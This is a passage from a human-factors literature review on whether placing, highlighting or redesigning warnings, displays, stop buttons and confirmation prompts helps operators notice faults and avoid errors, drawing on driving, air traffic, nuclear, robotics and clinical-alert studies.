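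Better placement could probably have helped with only 5 of the 38 missed events that had usable gaze recordings. Drivers never looked at the object in those 5 events. In the other 33, their gaze rested on the object for at least a tenth of a second, but they still did not report it. Researchers call this inattentional blindness.

Twenty-nine of the 33 involved the brake light, which was straight ahead, and none involved the child. But the brake light came on for only about two seconds, whereas the mannequin and the target stayed by the road until the car had passed them, so the result doesn't show that the centre of the view is the worst place for a signal. The text also overlapped the brake light, so the eye tracker could have counted a driver who was reading as looking at the light, and some of the 33 may have been reading all along. Either way, when a designer puts a warning in the same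 line of sight as absorbing text, the operator can miss it even with their eyes pointed straight at it.

The strip at the top of the batch record puts the dosing tank warning close to text that the operator is reading and filling in. Eye-tracking data from an ordinary shift would therefore show many fixations near the strip, but could not show how many of those fixations involved taking in anything about the tank.

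### Signals that are hard to miss, and what they cost

Designers can also make a signal more noticeable without moving it. In *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014) asked how noticeable a signal can be before it interferes with the operator's other work. Thirty air traffic specialists, five of them controllers, guided an aircraft along a route on a large screen. Occasionally, another aircraft far from the first showed a notification that they had to click on. Each participant saw five notification designs eight times each.

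| Notification | What the participant saw | Missed, out of 240 | Accuracy on the guiding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured text | Orange-red text in the aircraft's label | 20 | Better than with the shadow mask |
| Blinking text | Coloured text, on for 0.8 seconds and off for 0.2 | 21 | Better than with the halo or the shadow mask |
| Moving box | Coloured text with four yellow chevrons pulsing around the label | 0 | Better than with the halo or the shadow mask |
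| Halo | Circles closing in on the aircraft, starting from the one being guided | 0 | Worse than with blinking text or the moving box |
| Shadow mask | The rest of the screen darkened and the aircraft shook | 0 | Worse than with either text design or the moving box |

Control centres already used both text designs, with the blinking one reserved for urgent conflict alerts. Participants missed the blinking text as often as the static text. SEEV gives repeated flashing its top salience score, but that score evidently does not suit a few small letters. The chevrons moved around the outside of the whole label, and Imbert and colleagues suggest that the size of the moving area and its jerky rhythm made them easier to notice.

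The experiment also compared notifications at different distances from the guided aircraft. Participants took longer to respond to the more distant half, but missed 18 of those and 23 of the nearer half. All the notifications were more than 15 degrees away, outside the zone in which people see colour comfortably, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond to an alert in the middle of the scan path. It suggests that moving a warning somewhat nearer from the far edge of a screen may speed up responses without reducing the number of warnings missed.

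The halo and the shadow mask show the trade-off between noticeability and disruption. The halo comes closest to placement on the scan path, because its circles start at the aircraft the participant is already watching. Nobody missed it, but accuracy on the guiding task fell. Some participants called the halo too disruptive and judged the shadow mask unusable. Imbert and colleagues preferred the moving box for most alerts and would keep the intrusive designs for extreme emergencies.

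Zero misses in 240 is encouraging, but a true miss rate of about 1% could still produce that result. Participants were also told to put notifications first, and one arrived roughly every 30 seconds. An air traffic controller who sees an urgent alert once a month would have much less reason to expect one.

A warning that operators cannot help noticing is also hard to disregard when it is wrong. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students judge whether a simulated production process was normal, with the help of a warning that was either on or off. Students whose warning carried no useful information learned to discount it only partly, and they found it particularly hard to ignore when it was integrated with the reading they were judging. Placing the warning closer to the reading made students use it more, whether or not it was informative.

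The right response to a warning that is often false depends on how much information it carries. Suppose one batch in 1,000 has a fault, the tank's warning catches 99% of faults, and it also sounds in 1% of normal batches. The chance that a given warning is real is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09.$$

About ten warnings in eleven would be false. Under the earlier assumptions, the operator should still stop for every warning, because the 9% chance that it is true is well above the 1% threshold for halting. Placing the warning beside the sensor reading then helps, because it makes the warning harder to dismiss. But if a broken circuit sets off the warning at random, the warning is unrelated to the dose, and the same placement will cause needless halts.

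Meyer also distinguished two kinds of trust in a warning system. Compliance means acting when the warning appears, and reliance means assuming nothing is wrong when there is no warning. Placing the warning prominently could increase both. An operator with a large, clear warning in front of them may feel less need to compare the sensor with the pump total, even though that comparison is the only way to catch a fault the warning does not cover.

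False alarms can worsen performance on other tasks even when the operator handles each alarm correctly. In four experiments for a dissertation, Colcombe embedded an alarm in a cockpit display of nearby traffic and measured how well participants performed another task at the same time. They did worse on the other task when the alarm had a higher false-alarm rate. A designer who moves an unreliable alarm onto the operator's scan path should expect it to interrupt the work that already draws the operator's eyes there.

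### Cues that appear only when the operator has not looked

One way round this trade-off is to interrupt people only when they need it. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, used an eye tracker to decide when to show a cue. Twenty-five students, mostly with military training, each played a mission commander supervising three simulated drones that protected a convoy. The main screen showed a cue only if the commander had not looked at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds. The cue was a message, a change of colour or a blinking box. Messages appeared just above a timeline that commanders looked at a lot.

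Overall, scores were higher with the cues. The scores combined how much of the convoy survived, how long the mission took and how many late air strikes the commander reported. But the improvement was clear only among participants who had first completed a mission without the cues. Those who had the cues first did about equally well in both missions.

It is tempting to put the whole gain down to practice, but that does not fit. If the cues add $c$ points to the score and practice adds $p$ points to the second mission, the difference between missions with and without cues should be

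$$c + p \;\text{ when the cues come second,} \qquad c - p \;\text{ when they come first.}$$

If only practice had improved performance ($c = 0$), participants who had the cues first should have done noticeably better in their second mission, without them. They did not, which suggests that the cues helped about as much as practice did. This assumes that practice helps equally in both orders, and with about a dozen people in each order, chance could have produced much of the pattern. Jei and colleagues call for repeating the study with separate groups.

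It is unclear how the cues could have helped, because 88% of participants said they had not noticed them, and the eye-tracking data do not show commanders looking at the messages more. In a typical mission without cues, commanders fixated the timeline for 98 seconds and the message area directly above it for 6 seconds. With cues, they fixated the message area for slightly less time, about 5 seconds. Messages placed next to a heavily viewed part of the screen evidently do not get the same attention as information inside it.

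Jei and colleagues suggest that people may have used the cues unconsciously. That is possible, but they did not record whether commanders detected each event, and the cues did not significantly change how quickly commanders made their first decision after an interruption. The study is therefore weaker evidence about noticing than its scores suggest. The cues also appeared only on the main screen, so a commander looking at another display could not see them.

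### The automated task in the centre

All these experiments involve a signal that appears, but much of supervisory control consists of checking on automation that gives no signal. The most direct test of placement for this kind of monitoring is *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1997). Earlier studies had found that people monitor automation badly while busy with other tasks, but all of them had put the automated task at the edge of the display, so the poor monitoring might have been due more to the layout than to the automation. The 1997 study therefore put the automated task in the centre.

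Twelve non-pilots performed a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions over two days. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For six participants, the system's reliability stayed at 87.5%, so it missed one malfunction in eight. For the other six, its reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the system stopped working for everyone.

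Even with the gauges in the middle of the screen, the group with constant reliability monitored them poorly, but the group with varying reliability did not. Singh and colleagues found no sign that participants were trading one task off against another, and concluded that a central position cannot prevent this kind of failure. The same pattern had appeared with the earlier, peripheral displays, and it fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency.

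With only six people in a group, the experiment could not show whether centring the gauges raised detection considerably or not at all. For example, if the six with constant reliability had caught 40% of the failures on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the true average would run from about 19% to 61%. The experiment also had no group with the gauges at the edge, so any comparison of the two positions depends on results from other participants at other times.

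Singh and colleagues found people who monitored badly even with the task in the centre, which is enough to show that centring alone does not ensure good monitoring. Their sample was too small to show that centring has no effect, and they had no comparison group. Trained pilots might make better use of a central position than these participants did, though practice alone does not eliminate complacency. *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, an eye-tracking study of simulated landings, cites a review of 50 aviation studies in which experts scanned more efficiently than novices and paid more attention to the relevant instruments.

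It is also unclear what kept the second group attentive. If the system spent equal time at its two levels of reliability, it handled only about 72% of malfunctions on average. Those participants would then have seen more failures as well as more variation, and either could have given them a reason to keep checking. Adding failures or variation in a real plant would make the automation worse, so neither is an attractive remedy.

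An experiment with professionals gave little more support for an effect of placement. In *The Performance and Workload Effects of Task Re-location During Automation* (Hancock and Scallen, 1997), eleven qualified pilots tracked a moving symbol, monitored systems and acquired targets. When automation took over the targets, the target display moved close to the systems display, far from it or in between. The experimenters expected the close position to work best because the two displays served similar functions. Automation reduced tracking errors and sped up responses, but the close position did not produce the predicted benefit.

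Hancock and Scallen then offered a more favorable interpretation, in which only the close position improved both performance and workload. This is a weak reason to prefer the close position. When an experiment has several measures and few participants, one condition may reach significance on two measures while another narrowly misses it on one, even if the two conditions don't reliably differ. The pattern was worth testing again on a larger group.

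Changing the information on a display has sometimes had a much larger effect than these changes of position. At NASA, Abbott had sixteen pilots use a conventional electronic engine display and a new one that showed different information about the engines. They detected every failure with the new display and 57% with the old one. The form of the display changed along with its content, so the result does not show which mattered, but position was not the main change.

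### Whether the gain lasts through a long watch

Operators in these experiments kept watch only for short periods. The landing replays and rating forms took 10 to 15 minutes for each display, the air traffic task about 20 minutes, and the two convoy missions under an hour together. Singh and colleagues' sessions lasted half an hour, just long enough for the vigilance decrement to show, and theirs is the experiment in which a good position did not help. None of the studies tested the same signal in two positions over a shift of several hours, so it is unknown how long the benefit of the green borders would last.

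Operators will probably keep noticing some signals for longer than others. An operator still filling in batch records in the sixth hour will keep looking near a warning placed in those records, and has a fair chance of noticing a change there. But noticing is far from certain, since some drivers looked at the brake light and did not report it.

Placing two normal-looking readings in the center of a display makes them quicker to compare but gives the operator no new reason to compare them. Designers can reasonably rely on placement to help operators notice an alert that the system has already raised. If safety depends on operators checking the automation hour after hour while it raises no alerts, moving the readings to the center will not ensure that they do.

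## Do layout and display design reduce errors?

An operator who notices a problem in the dosing tank must still diagnose it, choose an action and operate the right control. Supporters of ecological interface design (EID) expect it to help most with diagnosis.

Early tests of this claim mostly used simplified plants. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month experiment with DURESS II, an interactive simulation of heating and pumping water. Participants used either an ecological display or a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments to start up, tune and shut down the plant, and to deal with routine and non-routine faults. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports that many laboratory studies had found better performance with ecological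 displays, and that a test with licensed operators at a petrochemical simulator had supported many of these findings. The nuclear industry had still not widely adopted ecological interface design. Lau and colleagues attributed this partly to a shortage of realistic tests, and set out to provide one.

### Six crews at a reactor simulator

The researchers worked with the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which has a full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor. Six licensed crews came from the plant that the simulator reproduces. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the six turbine operators. The researchers compared three sets of displays.

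| Display | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Traditional | The plant's original wall panels, redrawn on a computer as diagrams of pipes and equipment |
| Advanced | The same kind of diagrams, with small trend graphs and some combined graphics that process experts had added |
| Ecological | Graphics based on the plant's constraints, with traditional displays for the parts of the plant these did not cover |

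Operators could resolve the faults in three of the six scenarios by following plant procedures, but no procedure covered the faults in the other three. After seven hours of training, each crew worked through all six scenarios over two days, so it encountered each combination of display and scenario type once.

Each scenario had two phases. For the first five to ten minutes, no alarm sounded and the operators monitored the plant. The simulation then paused while they rated their workload, and the first alarm came within a minute of the restart. Crews spent the next 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the disturbance.

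Before the experiment, process experts listed what good performance would involve in each scenario. During the experiment, one of them watched the operators and scored each item from 0 to 3. The items covered omissions, wrong actions, response times and strategies, and Lau and colleagues averaged the item scores into one overall score. A higher overall score therefore means behaviour closer to the experts' solution, which is related to making fewer errors but is not a count of them.

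Averaged over all conditions, display type made no significant difference (p = 0.41), but its effect depended on the combination of scenario and phase.

| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that procedures covered | Little difference between displays | Little difference |
| Faults that no procedure covered | Markedly higher scores with the ecological displays | Little difference |

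This pattern accounted for 12% of the variation in scores (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02). Lau and colleagues plot the average scores without listing them, so the advantage is hard to express in points.

EID's originators designed it for events that nobody foresaw, so an advantage in this cell of the table fits the theory. The theory would also lead us to expect an advantage after the alarm, when crews still had an unfamiliar fault to resolve, but there was none. Lau and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, once operators have a plan, much of the remaining work is carrying it out, which requires less problem-solving. Second, the designers had not invented an ecological way of operating the controls, so crews used the same controls with every display. For the dosing tank, this would be like replacing three numbers with a wedge that reveals a leak, while leaving the stop control three pages down.

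Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores statistically for workload, which could have removed some of the benefit of a better display. Operators rated their workload on five questions, two of which asked about vague or missing information on the displays and about ambiguous feedback, so the ratings partly measured display quality. The ratings accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores, which limits the distortion but does not show its direction. The expert who awarded the points could presumably also see which display was in use. With six crews, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit in the other three cells, where it found "little difference".

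### The same layout and the same alarms

The Halden displays all had the same general layout, alarm displays and style of interaction, so a better-placed or more conspicuous alarm cannot explain the higher scores. The higher scores also appeared before any alarm had sounded. The experiment tested the effect of what a display shows, so it is no evidence for or against putting things where operators already look.

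In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, people monitored automation poorly even when its gauges were in the middle of the screen. The Halden experiment bears on this problem because its operators were also watching a plant that gave them no alerts, and different information on the screen seems to have improved their monitoring. But they watched for no more than ten minutes at a time, in an experiment where something was bound to happen, so we can't tell whether a mass balance would hold an operator's attention through a quiet night shift.

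The ecological displays differed from the others in both information and graphics, and Lau and colleagues offer both as explanations. Their experiment cannot separate the two because no display showed the same information in plain numbers.

An experiment by Ham and Yoon (2001) comes somewhat closer. They compared three displays for the cooling system of a simulated nuclear plant, all based on the abstraction hierarchy. Participants performed significantly better with the display that explicitly showed how the plant's basic jobs, such as pumping, served the underlying flows of mass and energy. Lau and colleagues did not regard this as a full test of EID, which usually relies on shapes that combine several readings, and they noted that the participants were university students. Still, the result suggests that the right information can help even without the shapes.

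### Related readings, together or apart

In one experiment on ecological displays, Catherine Burns, who was also on the Halden team, varied how close related items were in space and time. Students used the displays to look for sensor failures in a simulated fossil-fuel power plant. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) review her findings in a paper on air traffic control that is also titled *Ecological interface design*. Participants detected failures fastest with a display that integrated the items only a little, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated one. Burns stressed that the advantage of the most integrated display was that it showed the data in relation to one another, not that it contained more data or showed it better.

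This is the clearest evidence so far that arrangement can affect diagnosis. It agrees with the proximity compatibility principle, the rule that readings people must combine should be close together. Closeness should help people diagnose a stuck sensor because they have to relate several readings. Noticing one odd reading may take only a glance at it, and neighbouring items can interfere. Andre and Wickens had found no benefit from placing dials close together, but the students in their study made a single quick judgement from five dials, whereas Burns's participants had to diagnose a fault in a plant.

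The result does not show how close together two readings must be on the screen. Showing them at the same time instead of on successive pages may have helped as much as placing them near each other. Either explanation supports keeping the dosing tank's sensor reading and pump total on one page. The trade-off between detection and diagnosis is also easier to manage when an alarm detects the problem. A designer could then give the alarm its own uncluttered space and integrate the readings that the operator consults afterwards.

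### Faulty advice about aircraft

Supervisors of newer systems often have to judge a recommendation as well as a process. Borst and colleagues tested whether an ecological display helps people find the fault behind bad advice. They used a version of the display described earlier that draws unsafe speeds and headings as wedges. The sixteen participants ranged from master's students to a full professor, all at Delft University of Technology. All already knew the display, but none was a professional controller.

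The aircraft positions on the screen came from radar, while the wedges came from data the aircraft broadcast. In half of the test scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one, an error as large as field studies had found. Its wedge then pointed to the wrong place. This could leave a safe-looking gap between two wedges, although an aircraft steered into it would eventually come too close to another.

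An attentive person can catch the error, because a wedge should point towards the aircraft that causes it. How obvious the mismatch is depends on distance. If the position error $\varepsilon$ lies at right angles to the line between two aircraft a distance $d$ apart, the wedge is out by an angle $\Delta\theta$, where

$$\tan \Delta\theta = \frac{\varepsilon}{d}.$$

With an error of 7.5 miles, the wedge is off by about 37° when the aircraft are 10 miles apart and by about 11° when they are 40 miles apart, a distance an airliner covers in roughly five minutes. Borst and colleagues considered the mismatch too small to see when the aircraft are more than 50 miles apart. In dense traffic the wedges also overlap, so closeness on the screen no longer shows which wedge belongs to which aircraft.

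Eight participants therefore had a display that linked each wedge to its aircraft. Clicking on a wedge highlighted the corresponding aircraft, and moving the cursor over an aircraft lit up its wedge. The other eight had the same display without these links. In every scenario, a computer gave four pieces of advice, and participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each one. If they did neither, the computer carried it out. When the position error was present, three of the four pieces of advice were wrong.

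In complex traffic, participants with the links identified the faulty aircraft and explained the fault significantly more often than those without. In simpler traffic there was no significant difference. The finding in complex traffic needs repeating because its p-value was 0.046, each group had eight people, and the analysis included many other measures.

Better diagnosis did not clearly lead to better decisions. The group with the links rejected more wrong advice, but the difference was not significant, and both groups accepted wrong advice quite often. Only three of the sixteen participants rejected nearly all of it. Two of them had the links and had worked out an efficient method, clicking on the wedges near the proposed course before checking individual aircraft. Nobody had taught them this method, and training might have helped others benefit from it.

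The main explanation is that many participants used the "accept" and "reject" buttons to gain manual control of the aircraft rather than to judge the advice. The simulator allowed manual control only after an aircraft had received advice. Either button then gave participants control, so they pressed one and carried out their own plan. "Accept" was above "reject", and Borst and colleagues suspect that its more convenient position biased participants towards it, though they did not test the opposite arrangement. If they are right, the placement of the buttons helped lead participants to formally accept advice they had correctly recognised as bad.

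The links also had unwanted effects. In simple traffic with a fault, participants with the links took longer to respond and inspected more aircraft, the opposite of what the experimenters had expected. Borst and colleagues see a dilemma here, because an ecological display shows every workable solution, while an advisory system pushes the operator towards one. The more alternatives people can see, the more likely they are to disagree with the computer.

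Whether that counts as a failure depends on the display's purpose. If operators are meant to follow good advice quickly, extra inspection is a drawback. If the aim is human oversight, extra inspection is at least partly what the designer wants, provided that operators have time for it and make better decisions than the computer. The experiment does not show that their decisions were better, since both groups gave many more commands than the traffic required.

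### When the sensors are wrong

The misplaced wedge again raises the concern that operators will trust an ecological display when its data are false. Borst and colleagues think several experiments have resolved this concern, including some in process control and one on an aircraft display. They conclude that an ecological display is not especially vulnerable to faulty sensors if it shows the plant's constraints completely. Meeting that condition depends on the instruments as well as the designer.

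The leaking tank shows why. The display revealed the gap of 1.5 litres a minute only because a meter measured the outflow. Without that meter, software can estimate the outflow from the inflow and the rise in level:

$$Q_{\text{out}} = Q_{\text{in}} - \frac{dV}{dt} = 12 - 0.5 = 11.5.$$

When the display compares inflow, outflow and level, the gap is

$$12 - 11.5 - 0.5 = 0.$$

The gap between the two lines will always be zero, however large the leak, because the software calculates the missing outflow reading by assuming that the balance holds. The operator sees the lines coincide and has good reason to think the tank is sound. A display of raw readings would at least have shown a blank where the outflow reading should be.

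Extra instruments have the opposite effect, because they help the operator tell a leak from a faulty meter. If a second inflow meter reads 10.5 while the first reads 12, the operator has a strong reason to suspect the first meter rather than a leak.

Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson (2004) tested how much the sensors behind a display matter, in an experiment that Borst and colleagues also review. They compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, each with either a full set of sensors or a barely adequate one. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the full set. With fewer sensors, performance fell much more sharply on the ecological display than on the conventional one and ended up slightly worse, though that small difference could have been due to chance.

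*The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999) had already examined the problem with a simulated pasteurisation plant. "Location" here refers to where the sensors are in the plant, not where readings appear on the screen. For instance, a display might show the flow at a tank's outlet using a meter much further down the pipe. When dedicated sensors supplied the data, showing the plant's higher-order relationships appeared to help people diagnose faults. When the display derived those relationships from distant measurements, people still did better at detection and general reasoning than with a conventional display, but their diagnoses became less accurate.

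A leaking pipe illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that 12 litres a minute enter the tank and 10 leave it, so the level rises by the expected 2, but 1 of the 10 litres escapes from the pipe before reaching the outflow meter. The meter reads 9, so the display shows 1 litre a minute missing from the tank. The operator will correctly believe that liquid is escaping but will look for the leak in the tank instead of the pipe.

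Faulty sensors did not significantly harm participants' control of the plant during steady running, whichever display they used. On average, neither display was better for diagnosis or control. This result is less favourable than Bennett and Flach's conclusion about law-driven work, but the two are compatible if the benefit depends on the task and the data. Bennett and Flach summarised a targeted selection of experiments, and in several of them an ecological display did well when the sensors were good and the fault was unfamiliar. Reising's average included less favourable conditions, and the average over all conditions at Halden was not significant either. Bennett and Flach add that few studies have examined displays that people hear or feel, so there is little evidence on how to convey a broken constraint to someone who is looking elsewhere.

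A plant owner considering an ecological display should first check whether the plant has the sensors the display needs. If the plant lacks an outflow meter and the budget covers only the meter or new graphics, the meter may be the better purchase, because the graphics cannot reveal a leak without it.

### Reaching a stop button

After diagnosing a problem correctly, an operator still has to reach the control and activate it, and guards can interfere with this. In a 1986 experiment with emergency-stop buttons of the kinds common on machinery, people activated an unguarded button faster on average than a guarded one, and with fewer failed attempts. A mushroom-shaped button 3 inches across did better than an unguarded 7/8-inch one. Redesigning the surface of the mushroom head significantly reduced failed attempts in adverse conditions.

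These results support keeping a stop control simple. They concern errors as well as speed, because a failed attempt to stop a machine has the same effect as an error of omission. However, the experiment tested only deliberate presses, so it measured the drawbacks of a guard but not how many accidental stops a guard prevents. The two unguarded buttons also differed in both size and shape, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each.

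Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, varied the position and size of the emergency stop button separately. A teach pendant is a hand-held controller that a technician uses to move an industrial robot through a task so that the robot can repeat it. The technician can be within reach of the robot's arm during this work. In a Japanese survey that Collins cites, a third of injuries involving robots happened during programming, and half of those came from erroneous robot movements. Manufacturers were placing the emergency stop on the front, sides or top of the pendant, with no experiments to guide them.

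At the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, Collins built a pendant that could hold a button in ten positions. The button was either half an inch or one inch across, and its shape, height, travel and resistance stayed the same. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 watched a real robot from behind a barrier, with three fingers resting on a touch pad. When the arm moved erratically, they released the pad and pressed the button. After 20 practice attempts, each man made 60 stops, three for each combination of position and size. The following averages for each surface come from the times Collins reports for the ten positions.

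| Surface of the pendant | Half-inch button | One-inch button |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.128 s | 0.115 s |
| Right side | 0.146 s | 0.140 s |
| Left side | 0.167 s | 0.153 s |
| Top | 0.166 s | 0.160 s |

The button's surface and size both had a clear effect (p < 0.001 for each), but its exact position on a given surface made no significant difference. Collins explains that the front had an advantage because the hand could move more or less straight to a button there, but had to change direction to reach the edges. He recommends putting the emergency stop on the same surface as the other keys and making it larger than half an inch.

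Here, placement alone changed performance, which few of the display studies can show. But moving a one-inch button from the top to the front saved only 0.045 seconds. A robot arm travelling at 1 metre a second would cover 4.5 cm in that time, which could matter to someone standing next to it. The saving would not matter for the dosing tank, where an operator may have half an hour to respond.

The larger button was twice as wide and saved about 0.01 seconds on average. Under Fitts's law, this implies that the constant $b$ is about 0.01 seconds, a tenth of the figure in the earlier example. The law may describe these movements poorly because they were short and well practised, and because people can press a raised button without hitting its centre. Designers should measure times on the device they are building before relying on a value of $b$ from elsewhere.

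Collins's timer started when the fingers left the pad, so his times exclude noticing the fault and deciding to stop. He does not report how many presses were missed or accidental. All twelve men held the pendant in the left hand and pressed with the right, including the two who were not right-handed, so the difference between the left and right sides might reverse for people who hold it the other way. They also expected a malfunction on every trial. A technician who has not needed the button for months would probably take far longer to find it, and putting it in the same place on every pendant might then save more time than putting it in the fastest place on one.

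### Choosing among similar controls

Operators need to select the right control, not just reach it quickly. Wrong selections are too rare for most experiments to measure, so safety analysts often rely on tables of estimated probabilities. The best-known source is Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, whose method is called the "technique for human error rate prediction" (THERP). Analysts use it to identify where people could make errors in a task and estimate the probability of each error.

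A lecture slide from Hanover College's *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000) gives three estimates from Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1980 draft.

| Error | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Selecting the wrong control from a group of identical, labelled controls | 0.003 |
| Failing to recognise that an item directly in front of the operator has the wrong status | 0.01 |
| Turning a control the wrong way under stress, when its direction goes against what people expect | 0.5 |

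An error probability of 0.5 means the operator does no better than chance. This figure is a strong argument for controls that move in the expected direction, but it reflects both stress and an unconventional design, and does not show how much each contributes.

Suppose four tanks have identical, labeled "continue" and "stop" buttons, and the operator has a 0.003 probability of selecting the wrong button each time. An operator who presses "continue" 20 times a day for 250 days a year would make about 15 wrong selections a year. An operator who needs "stop" ten times a year would make one in about 33 years. Separating the "continue" buttons and making them look different would therefore prevent many more errors than doing the same for the "stop" buttons. But pressing the wrong "stop" button is worse, because the faulty pump keeps running while the operator believes it has stopped.

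These numbers are expert estimates, and the handbook openly acknowledges their uncertainty. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1980 draft gives a probability of 0.1, with a range from 0.05 to 0.5, that a person checking a colleague's work misses an error. Without objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, this estimate was extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors, who had found between 30% and 90% of defects, and from its authors' experience in weapons production. The estimates for selecting controls call for similar caution. They are more useful for finding the weak points in a task than for predicting how many errors a particular screen will cause.

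Later methods use simpler numbers. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a course for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes the worksheets for one of them, SPAR-H. An analyst starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for an action, then multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, training and the interface.

| Quality of the interface | Multiplier | Failed diagnosis | Failed action |
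|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Nominal | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Poor | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Missing or misleading | 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

On these assumptions, improving a poor interface to nominal cuts errors by 90%, and improving it further to good halves what remains, so fixing a poor interface prevents far more errors than refining an adequate one. The starting values also imply that people fail at diagnosis ten times as often as at action, so displaying the fault more clearly would help more than placing a button better.

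When three or more conditions are worse than normal, multiplying can produce a probability above 1, so the worksheet uses a correction. With $P_0$ as the starting probability and $M$ as the product of all the multipliers, the result is

$$P = \frac{P_0 M}{P_0(M-1)+1}.$$

High stress has a multiplier of 2 and a highly complex task one of 5. With a poor interface as well, $M$ is 100 and the probability of a failed diagnosis is about 0.5. With a good interface, only two conditions are worse than normal, so the analyst only has to multiply and gets 0.05. A good interface therefore prevents nine out of ten failures in a hard situation under this method. Because that reduction is an assumption built into the worksheet, using it to prove the value of a new display would be circular. One multiplier covers the whole interface, so the method cannot separate the effect of placement from that of salience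 or information.

THERP dates from before screens replaced panels in control rooms, yet most current methods still draw on its data. Controls on a screen do produce familiar slips. In process control, aviation and medicine, incidents have involved operators selecting the wrong control or typing the wrong value. But a screen can also put several selections where a panel needed one. A "stop dosing" control three pages down takes four correct choices, including the final press. If each choice goes wrong 3 times in 1,000, the chance of at least one error on the way is

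$$1 - 0.997^4 \approx 0.012,$$

or about four times the chance with a button on the wall. The operator would probably notice most of these errors on seeing the wrong page, and would lose a few seconds going back.

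## Do people still read a confirmation they have seen many times?

The dosing controller waits for an answer before every batch, so the operator cannot overlook the "continue" prompt as they might a warning in a corner of the screen, but they can accept it without reading it. An operator who starts 20 batches a day, 250 days a year, answers the prompt 5,000 times a year. If one batch in 1,000 has a fault, "continue" is the right answer all but five times a year.

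Operators pay less attention to a prompt the more often it appears, an effect called habituation. Pressing "continue" also becomes part of a practised sequence (finish the record, move the cursor, press), until operators press it as soon as they see the box, without making a decision. The sequence should be even easier to learn if the prompt always appears in the same convenient place. Placing a prompt on the operator's scan path helps with rare warnings, but it may make a frequent confirmation less effective.

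### Attention to software warnings

Anthony Vance and colleagues measured habituation directly in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them computer security warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and partly recovered between days. It fell much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. They also ran a three-week field experiment in which phone users saw warnings about what an app could access. Users heeded these warnings less over time, but again the decline was smaller when the appearance varied.

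Habits can also carry over to new prompts. In 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed different versions of a consent request to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a request resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. People could likewise accept a new and more serious prompt on the dosing screen out of habit if it used the same box and buttons as "continue".

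People do not ignore every warning, though. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, write that users click through more than 90% of browser warnings about insecure connections. A large field study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) found lower rates, about 70% in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. The browsers differed in their users as well as their warnings, but the gap suggests that people do not inevitably click through.

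### Why a high override rate does not prove error

When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, hospital software interrupts with an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a recent review, cites a study in which override rates for drug-interaction alerts ranged from 49% to 96% across healthcare systems, with a median of 87%.

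The same review describes a medical centre where doctors and other staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of these clinically insignificant. Someone with perfect judgement would therefore override 92% of them, so the override rate alone cannot show whether people are reading the alerts. If 8 alerts in every 100 matter, two doctors could each override 87, with one accepting all 8 that matter and the other overriding all 8.

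| | Overrides among the 92 unimportant alerts | Overrides among the 8 important alerts |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor who reads every alert | 87 | 0 |
| A doctor who overrides without reading | 80 | 7 |

To tell these doctors apart, a hospital has to check which alerts they overrode. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* does part of this for alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, and in 661 of those overrides they chose a reason that described a plan, such as repeating the measurement, checking the chart or talking to the patient. These plans look sensible, but the counts do not show how many users carried them out. The software also required users to choose a reason from a list, and people can also pick one without thinking.

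*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* provides stronger evidence of judgement. These alerts concern patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had a prior anti-inflammatory drug on record and about 4% when the patient did not. Someone clicking from habit would not distinguish so sharply between the two groups. The yearly override rate also stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no steady rise, although this does not show how individual prescribers' override rates changed as they saw more alerts.

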